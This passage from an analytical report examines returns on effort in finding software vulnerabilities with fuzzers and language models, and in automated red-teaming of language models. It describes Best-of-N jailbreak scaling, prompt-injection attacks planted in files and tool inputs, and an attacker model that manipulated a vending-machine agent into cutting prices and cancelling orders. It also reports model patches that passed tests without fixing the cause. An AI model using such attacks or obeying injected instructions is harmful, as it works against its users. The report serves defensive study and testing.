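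The Firefox count is a weaker measure of risk than it seems. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it causes certain kinds of crash, without checking whether an attacker could use it. Firefox also has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs to combine several bugs. Mozilla's logs also include failed searches, in which the models repeatedly tried a route that human researchers had used in earlier years. Each attempt failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

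### A fuzzer and a language model on the same code

Firefox's fuzzers and language models did not search under matched conditions. Google came closer to a fair comparison with V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google uses on V8 every day. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built specially for JavaScript engines. It runs continuously and usually picks up new code within hours. BigSleep is a language-model system that reviews each day's changes and writes test cases for any bugs it suspects. Groß, who works on Google's Project Zero security team, counted six months of reports, from April to September 2026:

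| What Groß counted | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes twice. BigSleep's early reports included many configuration problems with little effect on security, which the second row excludes. The third row also excludes duplicates and behaviour that the developers intended. Many duplicates are hard to spot because the same bug can crash the program in slightly different ways, and the tracking system then records it as two bugs. Groß calls the final result roughly a tie, which is reasonable because chance could easily produce a gap of eight between two equally productive tools.

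The two tools mostly found different bugs, with an overlap of 25% in the bug tracker. Groß expected this method to understate the overlap, so Project Zero also ran experiments to test which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both approaches could find. The overlap in these experiments was about 60%. Either figure leaves many vulnerabilities that only one of the tools could find, and Groß recommends using both.

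A company can't use the comparison to decide which tool would give more for the next dollar. Google's engineers have put some work into making the fuzzing system efficient but not BigSleep, and they haven't tuned either to find bugs as cheaply as possible. A cost per bug calculated today would mostly reflect how much work they have put into each tool's efficiency.

### Estimating what both searches missed

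Overlap can also help to estimate how many faults remain. Ecologists use a similar method to count the fish in a pond. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of the pond. Capture–recapture estimation applies this to faults, with one search doing the marking and another doing the recapturing. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ faults, and m faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is

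N = n₁n₂ / m,

and the estimated number that neither search found is (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m. The more two independent searches agree, the less they have probably missed.

For V8, n₁ is 45 and n₂ is 37. The value of m depends on whether overlap means the share of all distinct vulnerabilities that both tools found, or the share of one tool's finds that the other tool also made. The table covers both definitions, using the fuzzer's 37 finds as the denominator for the second.

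| Meaning of overlap | Overlap | Found by both | Estimated total | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all distinct finds | 25% | 16 | 102 | 36 |
| Share of all distinct finds | 60% | 31 | 54 | 3 |
| Share of the fuzzer's finds | 25% | 9 | 180 | 107 |
| Share of the fuzzer's finds | 60% | 22 | 75 | 15 |

If overlap is measured in the more usual way, as a share of all distinct finds, the estimate is either 36 or 3 missed vulnerabilities. The 60% rows are also partly hypothetical, because that percentage comes from a different set of bugs. Because so few finds were shared, the 95% range around the estimate of 36 would run from about 8 to 64 even if every assumption behind the method held.

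The formula's assumptions are a bigger problem than chance. It treats every bug as equally easy to find, but some are much easier than others, and those tend to be easy for everyone. A high overlap may therefore mean only that both tools found the same easy bugs. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and each of two tools has an 80% chance of finding each easy bug and a 4% chance of finding each hard one. Each tool then finds about 42 bugs. Together they find about 52, of which they share 32, or about 62%. The formula estimates that 3 bugs remain, when the true number is 48.

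Tools with different strengths cause the opposite error. Suppose a program has 60 bugs, 30 that suit a fuzzer and 30 that suit a language model, and each tool finds 90% of the bugs that suit it and 20% of the others. The two lists share about 11 bugs, and the formula gives a total of 101 instead of 60. Quick fixes can push the estimate up further. If developers fix a bug soon after one tool reports it, the other tool can no longer find it, so the tracker shows less overlap than the tools' abilities would produce.

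Estimates of this kind do not cover faults that neither search could recognise. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with one such group, logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. For instance, a program might show a file to the wrong user without crashing. Automated tools watch for crashes and similar failures, so they rarely detect these bugs. Anthropic tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

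Even a very low overlap between models' findings is difficult to interpret. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a study in which Echo, a security vendor, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential issues, of which 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three. The formula for unseen paths in the previous section, f₁²/(2f₂), suggests that 250 more issues remain, or about 170 after a correction for having only three searches. Any false alarms that Echo missed would inflate the estimate, because the three models are unlikely to make the same mistake and most false alarms would therefore count as issues found by only one model.

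Low overlap also doesn't prove that the models have different strengths. Each run may find a random few bugs from the same pool, in which case running one model three times would work about as well as running three models once. A small experiment hints at this. In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog "I've done some things", a programmer gave other models the files containing nine bugs that Mythos had found, without saying what to look for. Several models found four of the nine. One of them, Gemma 4, got extra attempts only because its server kept crashing, and on one of these it found a hard bug that only Claude Opus had found until then. To find out whether the models have different strengths, a tester would have to run each one several times and check whether the bugs it finds overlap more between its own runs than with those found by other models.

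### Searching again with a better model

If capture–recapture estimates are this unreliable, searching again is a more direct way to learn which bugs remain. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes such a search in the autumn of 2026 by the developer of radare2, a free program for taking apart and analysing other software. Its more than a million lines of code had already been through years of fuzzing and other automated analysis. Earlier that year, pancake had also fixed every bug from a search with OpenAI's models. Anthropic's free scanning service then sent 372 more reports, and pancake spotted no false positives among them. Many of the reports led to further bugs, and following up a single one could uncover four others nearby. The list eventually grew to about 1,500, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign.

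The second search's results are strong evidence that the earlier search left many bugs unfound. They are weaker evidence that one company's models are better than the other's, because the second search used a newer model, a different harness and instructions that pancake had prepared with an AI's help.

A few weeks after the April release, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet "bottomed on all the latent bugs" in Firefox. In November, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported that a different company's model had found another 81. InternetUA adds that all 81 were of high severity, and that the model also showed that 30 known problems were worse than people had thought. The three searches with published totals found 14, 180 and 81 high-severity bugs. The last number is well below the second, but Mozilla had kept searching and fixing in between,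 so OpenAI's model was working on code that other models had already searched.

Mozilla was also still fixing many security bugs by then. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them of high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Such counts are hard to compare over time because Mozilla used to bundle many internally found bugs into one public advisory. Three advisories for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. As Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026), Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug and has released new versions more often since September. The number of advisories can therefore rise without a rise in bugs. But each advisory covers at least one bug, so Mozilla fixed several times as many bugs in this one October release as it did in a typical month of 2025.

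Human experts can miss flaws, just as fuzzers can. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even a quantum computer should not be able to forge, had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The money bought a great deal even though it produced a single finding, because one good attack can make a signature scheme unusable, while a browser can remain in use despite hundreds of bugs. However, $100,000 is not a reliable guide to the usual cost of such a finding, because it leaves out the cost of searches that find nothing.

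### Whether the supply of bugs is running out

Mozilla was optimistic in April, writing that "the defects are finite, and we are entering a world where we can finally ..." Attackers have long had an advantage because they need only one bug, while defenders had to find every bug with tools that missed many. That advantage shrinks if models make every bug cheap to find. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug from Mythos that an elite human researcher could not have found. It expects this to continue because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that other people could understand it.

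Alternatively, each better model may find a new set of bugs that earlier models could not reach. The results from radare2 and the repeated searches of Firefox fit this explanation well. They also fit the discovery formula, in which a new method starts a new curve.

These views can be reconciled, because a finite stock of bugs can still have many layers. Nobody can tell yet whether each layer is smaller and less dangerous than the last, which is what matters in practice. To find out, researchers would have to search an unchanged version of the code repeatedly, first with one model until it stopped finding anything and then with a better one, and record the cost each time. The published Firefox searches used different models, different tools and unknown amounts of machine time, on code that kept changing.

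Mozilla's point about elite researchers is also weaker than it sounds, because Mozilla can only judge the bugs that a model has found and explained. Bugs too subtle for both the model and the engineers would never show up in that sample, so their absence is weak evidence that they don't exist. Mozilla acknowledges a risk that AI-written code will become too complicated for people to follow. In that case, the difficulty of finding new bugs could grow as fast as models' ability to find them.

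The bigger difficulty for Mozilla's view is that developers keep changing software and adding new bugs. BigSleep and Fuzzilli both concentrate on newly added code, and together they found between 50 and 70 distinct vulnerabilities in V8 in six months, or roughly ten a month in one component of one browser. Suppose developers add ten bugs a month and searches remove a fifth of the existing stock each month. The stock then settles at 50, where additions and removals balance. Searching twice as effectively cuts it to 25, and so does catching half of the new bugs before they enter the code, but neither brings it to zero. Mozilla plans to scan each change as developers submit it, to catch new bugs at that stage.

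The number of vulnerabilities made public is probably a poor guide to whether the supply of undiscovered ones is falling. In WeLiveSecurity's article, Tony Anscombe hopes that discoveries will peak and a calmer period will follow once AI has worked through decades of old software, though he allows that this may be "misplaced optimism". The number of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly security updates rose from 169 in April to 622 in July, with no sign of a peak. But the research group Epoch AI notes that public figures leave out vulnerabilities that someone has found but not yet disclosed. If that backlog is large enough, disclosures could keep rising for years after discoveries have peaked.

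### Review and repair as the limiting cost

That backlog already exists, because checking a report and repairing the bug still depend on people. By the time Ben Asher and colleagues had validated and submitted their first Firefox bug, Claude had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla eventually encouraged them to send everything without checking it first. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in six months the company's models had flagged more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000.

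Reports that pass review then wait for a patch. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to its public tally, quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Over those months, Anthropic disclosed about 21 vulnerabilities a day and projects patched about three. At that pace, clearing the existing backlog would take almost four years, even if Anthropic disclosed nothing more. The real backlog is probably smaller, since Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch.

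Mozilla kept up because more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, while others sorted reports, tested patches and managed releases. Mozilla mentions "long days" but doesn't give total hours, so the cost per fix can't be calculated. Few projects have that many people. radare2 has one maintainer, pancake, who works on it as a hobby and whose rules call for fixing and disclosing any known vulnerability within 24 hours. pancake's employer allowed a couple of weeks for the work, and pancake fixed about 200 bugs in four days with help from AI coding tools.

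By late 2026, AI had not sped up repairs as much as it had sped up searching, though it may eventually. Anthropic supplied patches with its radare2 reports, but pancake often had to rework them because they treated a symptom, ignored a design decision or left similar bugs in nearby code. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. Few of either model's repairs closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Six difficult cases may not represent ordinary bugs, and pancake's 200 fixes show that the tools can save an expert a lot of time, but the repairs in the study and in radare2 both needed someone who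 knew the code.

Further searching is worth less when there are too few people to make repairs. In the Microsoft cost equation, language models can sharply cut X·ΔN, the machine cost of finding the next bug, but they leave most of Y, the cost of handling it. A team that can repair 50 bugs a month will repair 50 whether its tools find 60 or 600. The longer list still helps the team choose the most dangerous bugs, but beyond that, money spent on reviewers and maintainers will reduce the risk more than money spent on searching. Anthropic has partly accepted this limit. According to its *OSS Scanner* page, the free service is for projects that can already keep up with serious reports, and many others are overwhelmed.

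Leaving known bugs in a queue is also risky, because other people may find them. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed the findings Anthropic had made public and counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had probably found at least some of those bugs, and an attacker with a similar model could do the same.

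## Automated attacks on language models, with more attempts and with better attackers

Testers can search automatically for faults in a language model's behaviour, as they do for bugs in a browser. The best-studied attacks are jailbreaks, which try to make a model answer a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse. A tester with more money can make more attempts with the same attacker, which raises n in the discovery formula, or build a stronger attacker, which raises the pᵢ. Each extra attempt costs about as much as the last, but a stronger attacker may need a large training run before it makes its first attempt.

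### How success grows with repeated attempts

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues measured how the success rate of their attack, Best-of-N jailbreaking, grows with repeated attempts. The attack sends a model many slightly varied copies of the same harmful request and succeeds if any copy draws a harmful answer. With 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 89% of the requests they tried on GPT-4o. Across several models, the negative logarithm of the attack success rate falls as a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts per request and a and b are constants that depend on the model. Once the attack has succeeded on most requests, that logarithm almost equals the share on which it has not, so this remaining share falls as a power of k.

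This is slower than the exponential decline one might expect. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on the 2024 data, which covered 159 harmful requests, and found that every request does follow the exponential. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because some are much harder to break than others.

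Their derivation needs one assumption. Near p = 0, the density of requests with success probability p must be C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. A small b means that many requests are very hard to break. The share unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all requests. For large k, only requests with small p still matter, and for those (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−pk). The share is therefore about

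∫ e^(−pk) C p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b).

Substituting u = pk takes the factor k^(−b) outside the integral and leaves ∫ e^(−u) u^(b−1) du, which is the constant Γ(b). Intuitively, the requests that survive k attempts are mostly those with p below 1/k, and the share of such requests shrinks as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density near zero has this form.

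The logarithmic curve from fuzzing is the limiting case b = 0, in which the density is c/p and each doubling of effort yields the same number of new bugs. When b is above zero, each doubling breaks the same fraction of the remaining requests.

For example, a tester might attack 1,000 requests whose success probabilities p have density 0.3·p^(−0.7) between 0 and 1, so that b = 0.3. The tester stops attacking each request once an attack on it succeeds.

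| Attempts allowed per request | Requests still unbroken | Newly broken since the previous row | Attempts per newly broken request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 769 | 231 | 4 |
| 10 | 441 | 328 | 15 |
| 100 | 225 | 216 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 113 | 112 | 1,150 |
| 10,000 | 57 | 56 | 11,500 |

From the second row on, each tenfold increase in the limit halves the number of unbroken requests, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. It also raises the number of attempts per newly broken request about tenfold. The first 1,000 attempts break 231 requests, and the last 650,000 or so break 56.

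These returns apply to a tester who wants to break everything on the list. They are different for an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request. If that request has p = 1/1,000, each attempt has that chance of success, however many have failed before it. The chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 1,000 attempts but less than 1% after 5,000. The steep rise in a tester's attempts per success therefore does little to protect any single request, unless its p is extremely small.

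For one model in the 2024 data, Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B, the attack's success rate rose faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request on the list within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

Two suggested explanations for why the power law turns up so often elsewhere have little to do with how models work. People who design benchmarks deliberately include both easy and hard items, and researchers are more likely to write about a curve that forms a neat line. If these explanations are right, the exponent b depends on the list of requests as much as on the model, and two developers can't compare exponents unless they used the same list.

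### Whether the power law holds at large budgets

Later work found that growth can change from polynomial to exponential. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied what happens when an attacker also adds adversarial text to each request. They describe the unbroken share after k attempts as

C k^(−ν) e^(−μk),

where ν plays the same role as b, and μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request has a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt, μ is about 0.01. After 1,000 attempts, the exponential factor then cuts the unbroken share by a further factor of about 22,000.

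Halder and colleagues found that attack success grew polynomially with the number of attempts when the attack used no added text or only weak versions of it. With strong added text, growth became exponential against Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, but stayed polynomial against the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5. A better attack can therefore change both the shape and the height of the curve for a weak model.

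Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the switch to an exponential. Biroli attacked small open models with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests and measured the exponent at different points along the curve. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. At an exponent of 0.1, doubling the attempts breaks about 7% of the remaining requests, while at 2 it breaks three quarters of them. Biroli explains this rise with a model in which the logarithms of the success probabilities follow a bell curve. Very hard requests are rarer in this model than under a power law, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale.

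Biroli attributes the exponential stretch to the limited size of the test set. Any finite list has a hardest request. Once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the average depends on that request alone, and the chance of failing on a single request always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the common curve until its hardest request determined the average, and larger subsets departed from the curve later, as the explanation predicts. The same reasoning accounts for the odd behaviour of Llama 3 8B.

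This is good evidence against treating an exponential tail as a property of a model, but it doesn't fully answer Halder and colleagues. Biroli's main experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of each request, and did not use the strong adversarial text that produced the exponential growth. Such text might really give every possible request some minimum chance of breaking. To find out, researchers would have to repeat that attack with longer and longer lists and see whether the bend moves. Biroli's models also had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models have.

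The end of the curve can mislead testers. When attacks quickly succeed on the last few requests on a list, the attack success rate reaches 100% and testers may see no reason to continue, even though the curve doesn't cover harder requests that were left off the list.

### Predicting a large attack from a small test

Attackers can afford many more attempts than most testers want to pay for, so a cheap forecast would be valuable. The obvious forecasting method underestimates the risk. Testers try each request 100 times, record its success rate, and use that rate to calculate the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. This assigns zero risk to every request that never succeeded in the test. But a request with a 1 in 200 chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing all 100 times, and it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

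Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate the whole distribution of success probabilities. They assume it is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on every request, including requests with none. The fit gives an exponent α, which corresponds to b above. If a share F of requests is unbroken after n attempts each, the forecast for N attempts is F·(n/N)^α. With α = 0.3 and 20% unbroken after 100 attempts, about 10% should remain unbroken after 1,000.

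Feng and colleagues tested the forecast on 159 requests, using three kinds of attack, two target models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method. The largest error among the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge was about six points. A tester can therefore learn most of what 1,000 attempts would show from a tenth as many.

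Larger tests also bring diminishing returns in the accuracy of the forecast. Quadrupling the test from 50 to 200 attempts per request reduced the average error from 2.3 points to 1.3. Cutting the list to 80 requests raised the average error only from 1.7 points to 2.1, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9. Even a small test is therefore useful for a rough estimate of risk.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random changes to the text worked less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a specially trained model. By 15 attempts the simple method had overtaken it, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the two judges. A tester who compared the two on single attempts would have prepared for ADV-LLM, even though the simple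 method succeeds more often when an attacker can try many times. The exponent α determines how quickly an attack catches up. Feng and colleagues describe a small α as the sign of rapidly growing risk, but their formula implies that a larger α means faster growth.

Forecasts get worse as they extend further ahead. Biroli used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. On the two models tested, the beta forecast missed the share of requests left unbroken by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9, while Biroli's own bell-curve forecast missed it by about 1.2 on both. The models were small and Biroli proposed the method that did better, but the result is consistent with the drifting exponent, since a fixed exponent can fit well over a tenfold increase in attempts and still fail over a hundredfold increase.

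Disagreement between judges can matter more than either kind of error. On the same answers from one model, one of Biroli's automatic judges flagged 4.4% as harmful and the other flagged 0.3%. When people checked a sample without seeing the judges' labels, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The bell-curve model predicted the growth in success well under either judge, so the shape of the curve seems fairly robust. But its height depends on the judge, so a developer who has to keep attack success under a fixed limit could pass or fail depending on which judge the tester picked.

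### More successes without new kinds of attack

Counting attempts also hides how much computation they use, because some attacks need far more per attempt than others. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four families of attack by the number of computing operations they use, and fits each with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Attacks that rewrite the request in ordinary language tended to get more success from the same computation than attacks that search for effective text by numerical optimisation. Misinformation was typically easier to elicit than any other type of harm. Money spent on an inefficient attack may therefore reveal little about what a sensible attacker could do with the same sum.

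A rising number of successes can also hide saturation. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves promising situations and explores further from them, to attack GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The model had tools for handling files, email and web pages, and some of the files contained planted malicious instructions. An attack counted only if one of these instructions led directly to a harmful action. Each attacking agent ran for 60 seconds with its own random starting point.

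Twenty agents found 10 attacks of four types. Increasing the number of agents to 100 raised the count to 54 attacks but added no new types. Returns were therefore nearly constant in the number of attacks, at roughly one for every two agents, and zero in the number of types. One passage in the paper gives the number of agents that found the 10 attacks as 50 instead of 20. If so, the larger run found more attacks per agent than the smaller one, but still no new types.

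A developer who can fix a whole type of attack at once gains little from the last 80 agents beyond some assurance that new types are uncommon for this attacker, since their 44 further attacks included none. Even if the attacks are independent, the rule of three only bounds the chance that the next attack is of a new type at about 7%. The experiment also used one target and a fixed set of twelve tools, which limits how many types could exist.

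With a filter that blocked suspicious text, the agents found only one type of attack, no matter how many agents there were. Fifty agents found 27 examples of it, so a tester who looked only at the number of examples might have concluded that the filter made things worse.

Chance had a large effect on all these experiments. Five runs of the same algorithm that differed only in their random starting point produced from 0 to 16 suspected attacks. Lengthening a single run from 20 to 150 seconds added only one suspected attack. Several short runs from different starting points therefore seem a better use of computing time than one long run, and a comparison based on one run of each method is very weak evidence of which method is better.

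### What a stronger attacker adds

The power law can be used to estimate the value of a better attacker. If a new attacker multiplies every small success probability by ten, it leaves as many requests unbroken after 1,000 attempts as the old one would after 10,000. In the worked example, the old attacker needs about 800,000 attempts in total to reduce the number of unbroken requests to 57, and the new one would need about 80,000. Building the new attacker would be worthwhile if it cost less than the roughly 720,000 attempts it saves. A better attacker is even more valuable if it can also break requests on which the old one had no chance, because no number of additional attempts with the old one would break them.

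OpenAI has made the largest published investment of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models. The model, also called GPT-Red, mostly looks for prompt injections, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, makes an AI agent act against its user's wishes. An attacker might use one to steal private data or delete files.

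Part of the gain comes from using attempts better, without any training. Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of using the same number of queries to the target. The attacker either made independent attempts or read the target's response to each attempt before making the next. It succeeded more often when it read the responses, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. The power law describes independent attempts, so it understates what an attacker can do with a given number of queries.

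Wallace and colleagues then trained a better attacker through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker and a group of defending models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. When the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. Automatic checks give no reward for attacks that an outsider could not realistically carry out.

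In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine different models, it learned to look for each model's weaknesses, and an attack that worked on one often failed on others. This variety matters to a tester as much as the success rate, because an attacker with only one kind of attack would saturate as the Go-Explore agents did.

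The final version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. They don't give its cost in dollars, so outsiders can't calculate how many ordinary attempts the same money would have bought.

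One experiment compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. Both models tried to extract private data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. They could move between scenarios and apply what they had learned. On the easier scenarios, the two made similar progress for the same amount of text generated. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder scenarios.

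This is the clearest evidence that a better attacker can find vulnerabilities that spending more on the old one would not. GPT-5.5 had stopped making progress while vulnerabilities remained, much like a fuzzer stuck at a check it can't pass. The evidence is thin, because it comes from ten scenarios and three runs of each model. The result also suggests that the expensive attacker is worth using only where the cheap one has stopped making progress.

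On scenarios from a public competition in 2025, GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in more cases than human competitors had. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

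### Testing the claim of a self-reinforcing cycle

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the model with GPT-Red in scenarios modelled on the same competition. The attack success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onward, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues expect training against tougher models to produce stronger attackers, which can then be used to make the next models tougher. If they are right, spending on attackers could have increasing returns.

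Kaur's test for a red-team campaign is whether it would break a model already known to be unsafe. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, so a weak attacker doesn't fully explain its result below 4% against GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 trial left out the extra safeguards that surround a commercial product, which would make real attacks harder.

But GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low figure may partly reflect familiarity with them. Wallace and colleagues tried to rule this out by withholding some attacks and whole areas of use from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the withheld attacks in every group and 89% in the best one, so it had clearly learned something general. These results are still much weaker than the headline figure, although the attacks were deliberately difficult and grading errors made a perfect score impossible.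 After a correction for one grading mistake, GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 competition, but they had written those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to this one.

An average success rate of 4% can also mean different things. If every scenario had a 4% chance of breaking on each independent attempt, 50 attempts would break about 87% of them. If one scenario in 25 always broke and the rest never did, further attempts would break no more. A user facing persistent attackers would be far safer in the second case. To tell the two apart, a tester would need the spread of success rates across scenarios, as in the forecasts by Feng and colleagues.

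Wallace and colleagues have good evidence that the attacker and the defender both keep improving during a training run. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, and the defenders became steadily more robust on separate tests. Defenders trained against a fixed attacker improved more slowly and ended up less robust.

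Models can keep improving under diminishing returns if the training budget grows fast enough, and OpenAI had used more computing power for each new attacker since GPT-5.2. The improvement on both sides therefore does not establish increasing returns. To test for a self-reinforcing cycle, OpenAI would have to hold the training budget constant for several generations and see whether the gains grew or shrank. A very robust defender could even slow the cycle, because an attacker that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, rather than once in 25, gets almost no feedback about what works.

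The cycle can also miss whole areas of risk. In its usual training setting, GPT-Red could change only one piece of content that the target would read, or a few unprotected files. It had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden information. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never tried. Self-play could bring GPT-Red's success rate close to zero without making those attacks any less effective, so part of the budget still has to go to people who look for them.

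Training an attacker is a fixed cost, which would normally bring increasing returns as the developer uses the attacker on more systems. GPT-Red can attack new models and products without retraining. But an attacker becomes less useful for testing a model once the developer has trained that model on the attacker's attacks. If the developer has to replace the attacker with every generation of models, training it is closer to a recurring expense than a one-off investment.

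### When attackers and targets both improve

The same problem affects any tester who keeps using an old attacker as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models in 2025. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A tester who runs the same attacker on each new model may see success fall even if the new models' safeguards are no better against a capable opponent. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) recommends measuring each model twice, once with a fixed attacker and once with one that is scaled up with the target. The difference indicates how much of the trend comes from the fixed attacker becoming weaker relative to the target.

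Canale studied how the computation needed to defend a language model grows with its size, by reanalysing experiments in which Howe and colleagues had trained small models to resist attacks while doing simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam. The models came in eight sizes, from about 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The computation needed to bring attack success down to 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78, so doubling a model's size raised it by about half. As a share of the computation used for the model's original training, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

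This would be encouraging if it held for chatbots and agents, but Canale doesn't claim that it does. The smaller models also went through more rounds of training under a slightly different recipe, which may have inflated their costs and made defence seem relatively cheaper for larger models. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but the range of plausible exponents among them was too wide to show whether defence gets relatively cheaper with size.

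Defence also depended heavily on the attacker used in training. When Howe and colleagues trained models against a weaker attack, the stronger attack's success rate did not fall to 10% for a model of any size. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Within the budgets they tried, more training against the weak attacker could not replace training against a strong one, much as GPT-5.5, on the attacking side, stalled on the harder scenarios.

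Canale's curve also assumes a final attack of fixed strength, but real attackers can spend more too. Howe and colleagues found that when both sides increase their computation, the attacker's gains outpace the defender's. Larger models learn to resist from fewer examples, so defending against today's attack can take relatively less computation even while a determined attacker keeps the advantage. A developer who budgets only for the attack used in the last round of tests will probably spend too little.

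## Expert attempts to break a model's safeguards

Developers also pay people to attack their models, often through bounties that reward anyone who gets past the safeguards. The usual target is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of forbidden requests, because building a weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack takes many steps, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step will make slow progress. Many of these exercises end with a report that experts spent thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak. How much assurance that gives depends on who the experts were, what counted as success and how they divided the hours among themselves.

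### Anthropic's classifier tests

The best-documented exercises tested Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check a user's requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples, which Claude helps write from a list of what is and isn't allowed.

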